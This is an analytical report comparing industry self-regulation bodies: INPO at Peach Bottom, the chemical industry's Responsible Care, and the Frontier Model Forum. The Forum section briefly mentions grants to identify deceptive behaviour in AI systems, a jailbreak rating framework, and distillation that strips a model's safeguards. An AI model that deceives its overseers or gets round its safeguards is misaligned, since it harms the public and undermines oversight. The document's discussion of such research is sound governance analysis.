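INPO took most of these steps at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The fullest account is a letter of 11 January 1988 from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the chairman of a special committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the federal regulator (Austin, 1988). Pate was defending INPO's record as well as describing the plant's, but Austin disputed very little of Pate's account in the covering letter.

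In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that performance was declining. They told the chief executive and chief operating officer that they were worried about supervision, standards and support from head office. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants, even though INPO had collected the relevant lessons.

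The regulator was reaching similar conclusions. Its June 1986 assessment criticised managers for concentrating on compliance instead of finding the root causes of problems. That month it also fined the company $200,000 over errors by four licensed operators, according to a later NRC account. The regulator's chairman met the company's chief executive privately in November. By then the company had begun an improvement programme, and INPO had raised its rating to 4 after an October inspection.

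On 31 March 1987 the regulator ordered both reactors shut after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigation then heard allegations that essentially every control-room operator had been inattentive or asleep at some time in the preceding months. INPO had warned of attitude problems for more than a year, but Pate's chronology mentions no visit on which INPO inspectors caught anyone asleep.

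INPO now had more opportunity to press the company. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five industry advisers, but the company sent its recovery plan to the regulator in August without properly consulting them. Later that month Pate briefed the board's special committee. He thought the plan might well win permission to restart, but told the directors that the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last.

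The chief operating officer travelled to Atlanta on 10 September to rebut this, saying that outside consultants had found the problems to be unique to the plant. The next day the president of the consulting firm told Pate that the problems came from the corporate organisation, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before. The company still told the regulator's commissioners on 14 September that the trouble was mainly at the plant, but the commissioners rejected the argument. A spokesman for their chairman, Lando Zech, called Zech's response the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard him give, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported.

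INPO inspected the plant again that month and put it back in category 5. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation, and gave way only when Pate insisted. In those interviews, people had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. Pate met the committee's chairman again that month. In his January letter, Pate set out the whole history and made recommendations. He sent it to the directors rather than to the executives who had resisted INPO for three years.

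Austin replied that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but said that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that the company announced a new president in March. That August the regulator imposed its largest fine until then, $1.25 million, and the company decided not to contest it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

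INPO had identified the weakness at head office 27 months before the shutdown, but neither low ratings nor private meetings persuaded the executives to deal with it. By January 1988 the directors were also under other kinds of pressure. Both reactors had been idle for nine months, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) had told the company to reduce the energy costs it was recovering from customers, after two state offices objected to customers paying for replacement power. INPO's letter probably influenced who left and what the board tried to fix, but the federal order had made inaction very expensive. This fits Askell and colleagues' suggestion that INPO succeeds partly because it is backed by a regulator that can impose real sanctions.

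### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. Their capacity factor, the share of their maximum output that they produce, was about 86 per cent in 1999 and above 90 per cent in the three years before the 2010 Claims Journal article. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, and that radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near record lows at the end of 2024.

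Capacity factor measures reliability, and it can mislead about safety because an operator can raise output for a while by postponing maintenance. Still, reliability and safety often go together. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Preventing the faults that cause such shutdowns therefore pays for itself, which makes INPO's work easier.

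It is difficult to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Rees, who conducted well over one hundred interviews, describes a transformation in safety practices and gives INPO a leading part in it. Interviews are a good way to find out how INPO changed managers' behaviour, but a poor way to measure how much. Camacho also reports that modelling research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model's estimate of what would have happened without INPO depends on its assumptions, and no group of American operators stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison.

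The regulator's influence is particularly hard to separate from INPO's, because the two bodies inspected the same plants in the same years and now share work. The regulator uses operating data that INPO collects, and it accepts INPO-accredited training programmes as meeting a federal rule. The regulator's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that today's high safety levels are possible because of INPO, whose process he called "way more intrusive" than his own agency's. He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. If the cuts go ahead and performance holds up, INPO will deserve more of the credit, though a decline could take years to appear.

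Competition and changes of ownership may also have contributed to the improvement. NEI's president credited competition with much of the industry's success, and a plant that sells into an open market loses money whenever it stops. But the capacity factor had risen by about 26 percentage points by 1999, when restructuring was only a few years old. Competition can hardly explain most of that rise, although operators who expected it may have improved early. Competition could explain more of the later gains. Comparing plants that changed hands with plants that did not would help isolate the effect of ownership, since both groups belonged to INPO.

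One prominent failure, at Commonwealth Edison, also counts against the more enthusiastic accounts of INPO. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in the late 1990s INPO concluded that the company's nuclear programme, then the largest in the country, "has never run well". Commonwealth Edison had by then belonged to INPO for nearly two decades.

### Secret ratings

INPO does not publish its ratings, and members may not pass its reports to outsiders. People living near Peach Bottom, customers and investors could not learn from INPO that the plant had received its lowest rating more than a year before the shutdown. Secrecy also protects INPO, because outsiders cannot easily check whether it rates its funders too generously.

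Outsiders cannot settle even simple questions about INPO's results. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for precursors of more serious ones, by 2030. In its January 2025 account, INPO said that this "is proving to be challenging". A year later its executive Jeff Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, for example if the early targets were easy, but an outsider would need the underlying figures to know.

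INPO replies that its inspections depend on candour. Plant staff talk frankly because they expect INPO to use what they say privately and constructively, and INPO fears it would lose information if outsiders misused its reports. This is plausible, since an operator who expects to read his remarks in a newspaper or a lawsuit will probably say less. Confidentiality is also incomplete. The insurer sees the reports, and if INPO finds a breach of federal regulations that the company has not reported, it makes sure the regulator hears of it.

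But secrecy does not guarantee candour. Peach Bottom's executives kept their investigation even from INPO. The argument for confidentiality is stronger for what individual employees say than for a plant's overall rating. Publishing the ratings would still be risky, because companies would have more reason to dispute each one and inspectors might become more reluctant to give a 5.

### What AI governance writers take from the case

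Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works on AI governance that draw on nuclear history, and names domestic safety regulation as one of four areas where they apply nuclear precedents. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that voluntary initiatives can make good use of the companies' expertise, but two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they do not expect the companies to manage alone.

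Reddy is more interested in the insurance arrangements, because retrospective premiums gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. Under a similar rule for AI, each frontier developer would pay part of the bill for a competitor's disaster, so it would have a reason to want that competitor inspected. RAND's study of AI security, which draws on several industries, describes an industry-led consortium that would certify compliant firms. RAND is more doubtful about self-regulation among companies under competitive pressure.

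AI lacks several of INPO's advantages. INPO's inspectors rely on decades of trial and error with similar reactors and on models of how those reactors fail, while AI developers are still working out what a good safety standard would contain. Frontier developers do not need a federal licence that a regulator could suspend. It is also less clear that an accident at one AI company would harm the others. A catastrophe might bring restrictions on all of them, but after a smaller incident customers may move to a competitor, which a utility's customers in 1979 could not do.

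The new reactor companies may be a closer parallel than the old utilities, because they compete on design and guard their intellectual property. INPO has had to sign non-disclosure agreements before some of them will talk to it. Camacho reports that by April 2026, 11 reactor vendors had joined its supplier programme and another seven had signed non-disclosure agreements. But of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged. Scott Morris, a former official of the federal regulator, told Camacho that newcomers tend to regard INPO as more red tape because they have not seen the benefits. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework before the company knew how the regulator would oversee small commercial reactors.

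## Responsible Care: a chemical industry programme that began without penalties

Chemical companies came to depend on one another's reputations, much as the nuclear operators had. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company with a clean record could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

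The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety commitments. The association adopted the programme in 1988, its members ratified it in October 1989, and companies had to take part to remain members. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

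### What members had to do

Responsible Care began with ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices in total, covering community relations, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

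Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one by the time King and Lenox wrote. They attribute this partly to antitrust rules, which often restrict the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. Expulsion was also a fairly mild threat because, as Jennifer Nash observes in a study of trade associations' environmental codes, a company can benefit from much of an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

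A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". To help members, the association held thousands of meetings a year where they could discuss problems. It also relied on embarrassment, because it believed that a chief executive whose company lagged behind would feel the disapproval of the others.

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested the programme's openness by calling 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated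 their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

### Did members clean up faster than other companies?

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law requires American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, and owned about a third of the facilities.

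A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each chemical, the federal government sets an amount above which a company must report an accidental spill. They divided the pounds released by this threshold:

toxicity-weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold)

One pound of a highly toxic chemical with a threshold of one pound therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a threshold of 5,000 pounds.

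They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so a large plant with high emissions could score well if similar plants emitted more. Each company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

Members' scores improved more slowly than those of other companies from 1990 to 1996. The difference was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of annual changes. It was statistically significant, but not after King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

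King and Lenox also compared total toxicity-weighted emissions before and after the programme started. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by less than 2. The whole industry cut these emissions by nearly half over the ten years, so members did become cleaner, but King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care was the reason.

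Measurement error could have affected the result. King and Lenox knew how many people each facility employed in 1996 and estimated most earlier figures from a production ratio that companies include in their toxic-release reports. Companies calculate this ratio inconsistently, so a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990.

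### Why poor performers might join

Responsible Care could be especially attractive to a company with a bad record, because membership made it look like the other members. After an accident, a company could also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A company might also have joined in good faith, to learn from others how to reduce its pollution.

King and Lenox found that members in 1990 were dirtier than other companies of similar size in the same branches, and were more often in dirty branches. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation. The finding fits the idea that poor performers used membership as cover, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the first participants did not choose Responsible Care separately. They already belonged to the association, founded in 1872, when it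 made the programme compulsory. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the companies that left, and King and Lenox did not find that polluters rushed to join.

Differences between members and non-members make it hard to estimate the effect of Responsible Care. The programme will seem less effective than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, and more effective than it is if they join when they are about to clean up anyway.

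In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local officials press a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, the company may then find it cheaper to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody in Louisiana applied any pressure. Comparing pollution at such plants with pollution at similar non-member plants can then show the programme's effect. Another instrument was whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

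The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana. This assumption is debatable because companies often use the same technology at several plants. The statistical checks gave no sign of a problem, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove such an instrument valid.

An early draft of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, members' plants emitted roughly a fifth more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The correction reduced the difference to about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Much of the apparent harm was therefore due to the kind of company that joined.

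The final article, published in 2013, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and reached a less favourable conclusion. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year. The change between versions suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and the statistical model, so the 15.9 per cent figure deserves some caution. None of these estimates supports the claim that Responsible Care made plants substantially cleaner.

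### Fewer accidents

The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, before the association required outside certification. They counted serious accidents, which their presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, defines as those with at least one death or three people in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

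The instruments were again questionable because they measured the pressure that pollution rules put on a company, and a company that replaces old equipment to satisfy those rules may also make its plants safer. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching cannot adjust for differences that the data do not record, but both methods indicated that the programme reduced accidents.

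One likely explanation is that a company itself pays for much of the damage from an explosion, through lost production, ruined equipment and claims from injured workers, while more of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A company would therefore have good reason to adopt a safer procedure it learned from another member, even if nobody could punish it for refusing. Managers may also have taken the safety codes more seriously because the programme was a response to Bhopal.

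The advantage may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency had introduced its own rules for preventing chemical accidents, which applied to both members and non-members.

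### Compulsory certification

By 2002 the association had several reasons to change the programme. Government rules had caught up with much of it. According to Quality Digest, 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent still did. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognised or supported the programme. Academic criticism may also have played a part. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in the reform.

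Members argued intensely about outside certification before the association approved it in June 2002. Under the new system, accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its facilities. Every member had to complete its first audits between 2005 and the end of 2007, and must renew its certificate every three years. The association also began requiring members to disclose environmental data on its website.

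The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. An early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that certification does not require the company to meet a set level of emissions. A company can therefore pass the audit and still pollute heavily.

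The published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

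There is no good evidence that outside certification made Responsible Care effective, but these results do not prove that it was useless. Serious accidents are rare, so even a fairly large sample may miss a modest improvement. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming. If they improved in advance, a comparison that starts the new era in 2005 would count some of the benefit in the earlier period.

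The association gives a more favourable account. When Lenox presented further research on the programme in 2002, the association's spokesman, Yosie, answered that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. He also pointed to the recognition Responsible Care had received at that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, as Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reported that since 2017 members had cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent, greenhouse gas intensity by 14 per cent and sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39 per cent. It also reported nearly 1,200 audited facilities.

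These may be real improvements, but the association does not compare them with changes at non-member companies. Intensity figures measure emissions relative to activity, so they can fall while a company's total emissions rise.

### Were missing penalties the problem?

King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, and others have often drawn the same lesson from Responsible Care. The pollution studies partly support this conclusion. For more than a decade the association ran the programme with no real penalties and very little outside checking, and its members did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies.

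The studies cannot show that penalties would have changed this, because the association never used them. Even the 2005 reform mostly added inspections rather than penalties. King and Lenox cite INPO as a success backed by a regulator's sanctions, but they note that its members were also fewer and competed less.

The content of the codes may have mattered just as much. A company could comply fully with the pollution code and keep its emissions almost unchanged, so a fine for breaking the code would have achieved little. This would also explain why certification had no visible effect on emissions. The auditors were enforcing a requirement to have a management system, which members could meet without polluting less.

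Responsible Care may also have helped companies outside it. Its codes directed members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members. In that case, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefits. But new government rules are at least as plausible an explanation for the faster improvement among non-members, although they would not explain why members failed to keep pace.

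The accident study most directly challenges the usual lesson, because it found a benefit when the programme had neither penalties nor outside certification. It suggests that voluntary sharing can work when a company gains from using what it learns. Penalties probably matter more when the company would bear the cost of an improvement and others would get most of the benefit.

King and Lenox think sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, because companies might use penalties against their competitors. Those outsiders would need reliable information on each company. The chemical industry's compulsory reports of toxic releases were an unusually good source, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

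## The Frontier Model Forum: members, board, money and work

King and Lenox wanted informed outsiders to hold an industry's members to their promises. The first large joint body of AI companies, the Partnership on AI, gave half the seats on its board to people from outside business. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Universities, research institutes and campaign groups also became partners. The Partnership could publish recommendations and bring people together, but it could not make a company change a product.

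Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Access Now said in its public resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. The two also increasingly disagreed on policy, as Access Now campaigned more for bans on facial recognition and similar surveillance technology. Many other non-profits stayed, so the letter gives only one member's view. But it does show the limits of equal representation, which gave outsiders a say in what the Partnership published but not in the companies' decisions about their products.

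### A body for companies only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, with no outsiders on its board. In the joint announcement, Anthropic (2023) and the other founders promised to use their technical expertise to improve tests and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the same announcement on Google's site, lists safety research first among the objectives.

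The founders also planned an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names six directors, one from each member company, and mentions no advisory board.

The Forum has a narrower focus than the Partnership, concentrating on severe risks to public safety, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. This probably makes agreement easier, because no member wants its model to help with either, and the Forum avoids subjects such as facial recognition, on which companies and campaigners disagree.

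### Who belongs and who does not

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) listed the same six members for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. Meserole is the Forum's first executive director, appointed by the founders in October 2023. The Decoder reported that he had previously directed an AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

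The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three criteria:

1. Capability: the company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. Safety record: it must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It must also support safety research, including tests by third parties, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment.
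3. Contribution: it must take part in the Forum's activities and help to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The second criterion is the most demanding because an applicant must show that its process could stop a release, although the process need not ever have done so. The criteria do not specify how safe a model must be or what happens if a member later weakens its reviews.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company could therefore be nearly a year behind the leaders and still pass the capability test. The Forum chose this definition to include more of the companies that could contribute.

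Futurism noted in 2023 that Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were missing from the new body. Meta joined the following year, but xAI was not among the six members that Meserole listed in 2026. The Chinese developers are not members either. Given the 12-month rule, lack of capability is unlikely to explain all these absences. Some companies may not have applied, or may see little benefit in paying for a body that their competitors control.

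DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would be an especially awkward member. Meserole noted in his testimony that it had been accused of adversarial distillation, or training a model on the outputs of American companies' models without permission. He also warned that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If he is right, the Forum's members cannot contain these risks by improving only their own products, and the developers they most need to influence are unlikely to join.

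### The board

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, as American trade associations usually are. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq has republished. Anthropic therefore has as many seats as Google, a far larger company. This should make it harder for the largest members to dominate.

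Most directors work on policy. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists these six:

| Company | Director | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
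| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

INPO's board, by contrast, consists of chief executives. The Forum's directors can commit their companies' policy staff and probably some of the companies' research time. Delaying a profitable model would need approval from someone more senior. According to the tax filing, each director worked an average of one hour a week for the Forum, though that was in its first year.

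### Money and staff

Members' dues pay for the Forum. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Its tax filing lists $2 million in dues for the year to June 2024, labelled "FY 2023". The matching amounts suggest that both $2 million figures cover the same year, despite the different labels.

The membership page does not list the fee. If the four founders paid the $2 million and all six members paid the $3 million, the average was $500,000 each in both years. The filing also records $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June 2024, which could be one member's dues. INPO's budget per member is about ten times as much, but INPO has to send teams into every American nuclear plant.

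The Forum spent $1.03 million in the year covered by the filing, about half its income, because it was still being set up. Meserole started in October 2023 and the next employee in March 2024. The Forum paid its officers $288,172 over the year. Meserole was the only salaried officer, so he was earning at a rate of nearly $400,000 a year. The filing also lists his pay as $88,172, which appears to cover only the last three months of 2023.

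The Forum paid lawyers $202,278, about a fifth of its spending and two and a half times what it paid in wages to everyone except Meserole. Some of this presumably paid for the ordinary legal work of starting an organisation. The rest may have paid for the antitrust advice that a body of direct competitors needs.

The filing also indicates that the Forum had no whistleblower policy and that no accountant had audited its financial statements. Neither is very surprising in a new organisation with so few staff.

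The share of the Forum's spending that went to programmes apparently rose from 55 per cent in the 2024 financial year to 61 per cent in 2025, while administration fell from 42 to 35 per cent. Fundraising and other development work took the remaining 3 and 4 per cent. With $3 million a year, the Forum can organise expert meetings and publish the results, but it could hardly inspect the safety work of six of the world's leading AI developers.

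### From a working group to a biosafety threshold

The Forum has four workstreams: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks. A frontier AI framework is a company's policy on severe risks. It typically describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take if a model reaches them. Each company writes its own, so the same term can mean different things in different frameworks.

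The biology workstream shows how the Forum tries to bring these policies closer together. Biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies met bi-monthly to discuss how someone might misuse a model, how to test for this, which results should cause concern and what safeguards to use. Their meetings informed three issue briefs.

The first, in December 2024, classified biological safety tests by method and area of biology to give members a common vocabulary. The second, in March 2025, proposed sorting test results into three tiers based on whether they should be public, shared only with trusted experts, or kept private by the company. The tiers address the risk that a detailed report on how a model helped with dangerous biology could itself help an attacker.

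The Forum published the third brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, on 12 May 2025. The Forum presents it as an account of "emerging industry consensus" on one core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may require further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. The brief also gives initial guidance on the evidence a company should use to decide whether a model has reached that threshold.

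This threshold is more specific than Responsible Care's pollution code, which set no amount. But nothing in the Forum's account of the brief requires members to adopt it. If two members accept it but reach opposite conclusions after testing similar models in different ways, neither the annual report nor the membership criteria provide for anyone to decide which is right or to make the other add safeguards.

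The brief can still affect what members do. A company that has to publish safety guidelines will find it easier to use a threshold its competitors already accept, and harder to defend a much weaker one. Once published, the guidelines are a public commitment that journalists, customers and the company's own employees can quote back to it.

Formal standards could add more pressure. Meserole told Congress that work was under way to standardise frontier AI frameworks, citing a project at INCITS, an American standards body for information technology. A standard is usually voluntary too, but a government or a large customer can make it a condition of a contract. The Forum cannot bind companies itself, but it contributes to standards work, so its briefs may eventually bind them through other institutions.

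### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's largest financial contribution to research is the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research and is separate from the Forum's operating budget. In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to the new fund. The annual report now describes it as a $12 million initiative. Besides the four companies, the report lists four philanthropic supporters: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype. It does not break the total down by donor.

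The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In November 2025 another 11 recipients shared more than $5.2 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, but Meserole puts the Forum's research funding at more than $10 million, so he may also be counting other grants.

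One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research group SecureBio. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, and measures whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Nemesys Insights used another grant to write roughly 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about bacterial threats. It had not yet released them when the Forum published its annual report, because reviewers were still checking whether publishing them would be dangerous.

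Any developer can use tests like these, which makes them an inclusive benefit in Olson's sense. The annual report lists only the four founding companies as corporate supporters of the fund, but Amazon, Meta and companies outside the Forum can also benefit from the research. This looks like mild free-riding, though Amazon and Meta joined after the founders had set up the fund, and their dues now help pay the staff who run it.

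The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. At most about $2.8 million remains after the two rounds, before any management costs.

The change probably saved the fund from a long interruption, but it also removed an outside manager that had given researchers some protection from the member companies. Recipients develop tests that could show a member's model to be dangerous, and the body that now pays them answers to a board made up of those members. The annual report describes no rule that keeps member companies out of grant decisions. There is no sign that members have interfered, and the Virology Capabilities Test could produce results that embarrass them.

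### The Forum and the five conditions

Measured against the five conditions of collective impact, the Forum does best on the ones that require the least from its members.

| Condition | What the Forum has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Common agenda | Three mandates and a shared concern with severe risks, but no published target | Partly |
| Shared measurement | Common terms, a core biosafety threshold and a first scale for rating jailbreaks, but no published set of comparable results | Partly |
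| Mutually reinforcing activities | Joint grants and pooled expertise, though each member tests and protects its own models | Partly |
| Continuous communication | Regular expert meetings, and an information-sharing agreement since March 2025 | Largely |
| Secretariat | A full-time director and paid staff, though the members control the board and the budget | Largely |

The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies, governments and others share information. These are all activities, so the Forum could publish more briefs and fulfil its mandates without anyone knowing whether its members' models had become safer. Strive's partners committed to outcomes, such as more children being ready for school, and could later check whether they had achieved them.

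A comparable target for AI would have to be one outsiders could check. For example, all six companies could promise to run the same biological test before every major release and publish the results in the same format. Members would probably resist this, as charities often do, for fear of looking worse than the others.

In 2026 the Forum moved closer to shared measurement by releasing a method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the method as preliminary. The Forum took three years to get this far, which fits the 2018 study's finding that fewer coalitions fully develop shared measurement than fully develop a secretariat.

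### Who checks the members?

Futurism called the new Forum "mostly symbolic" in 2023 because no government could enforce its rules with fines or other sanctions. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects from computer security to outside assessments of AI companies. But the criticism still applies, because the Forum's published criteria and annual report contain no penalty for a member that ignores its recommendations, and the members' own representatives oversee the organisation.

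Judging by their titles, none of the publications on that page reports whether members follow the Forum's advice. The technical reports explain how a company could put a safety framework into practice, but a reader who wants to know whether Meta or OpenAI has done so must rely largely on what each company publishes about itself. INPO, by contrast, does rate plants. It keeps the ratings secret, but a plant's chief executive and insurer can act on a bad one.

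Membership could also make a company look safer than it is, as it may have done for polluters in Responsible Care. The Forum requires members to have a "track record of safety", so a customer might reasonably take membership as an endorsement. There is no evidence that poor performers have used the Forum in this way, and its members publish more about their safety work than many other developers do. Without information on compliance, though, outsiders cannot tell whether a member follows the recommendations it helps to write.

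Meserole told Congress that he had joined the Forum because, as models grew more powerful, the industry would need trusted channels for telling the public and policymakers about capabilities and risks. He said he would not lobby for specific policies, because doing so could make those channels less credible. On this view, the Forum has a more modest role than policing its members, and it is unfair to criticise it for failing to punish them, since its founders never gave it that job.

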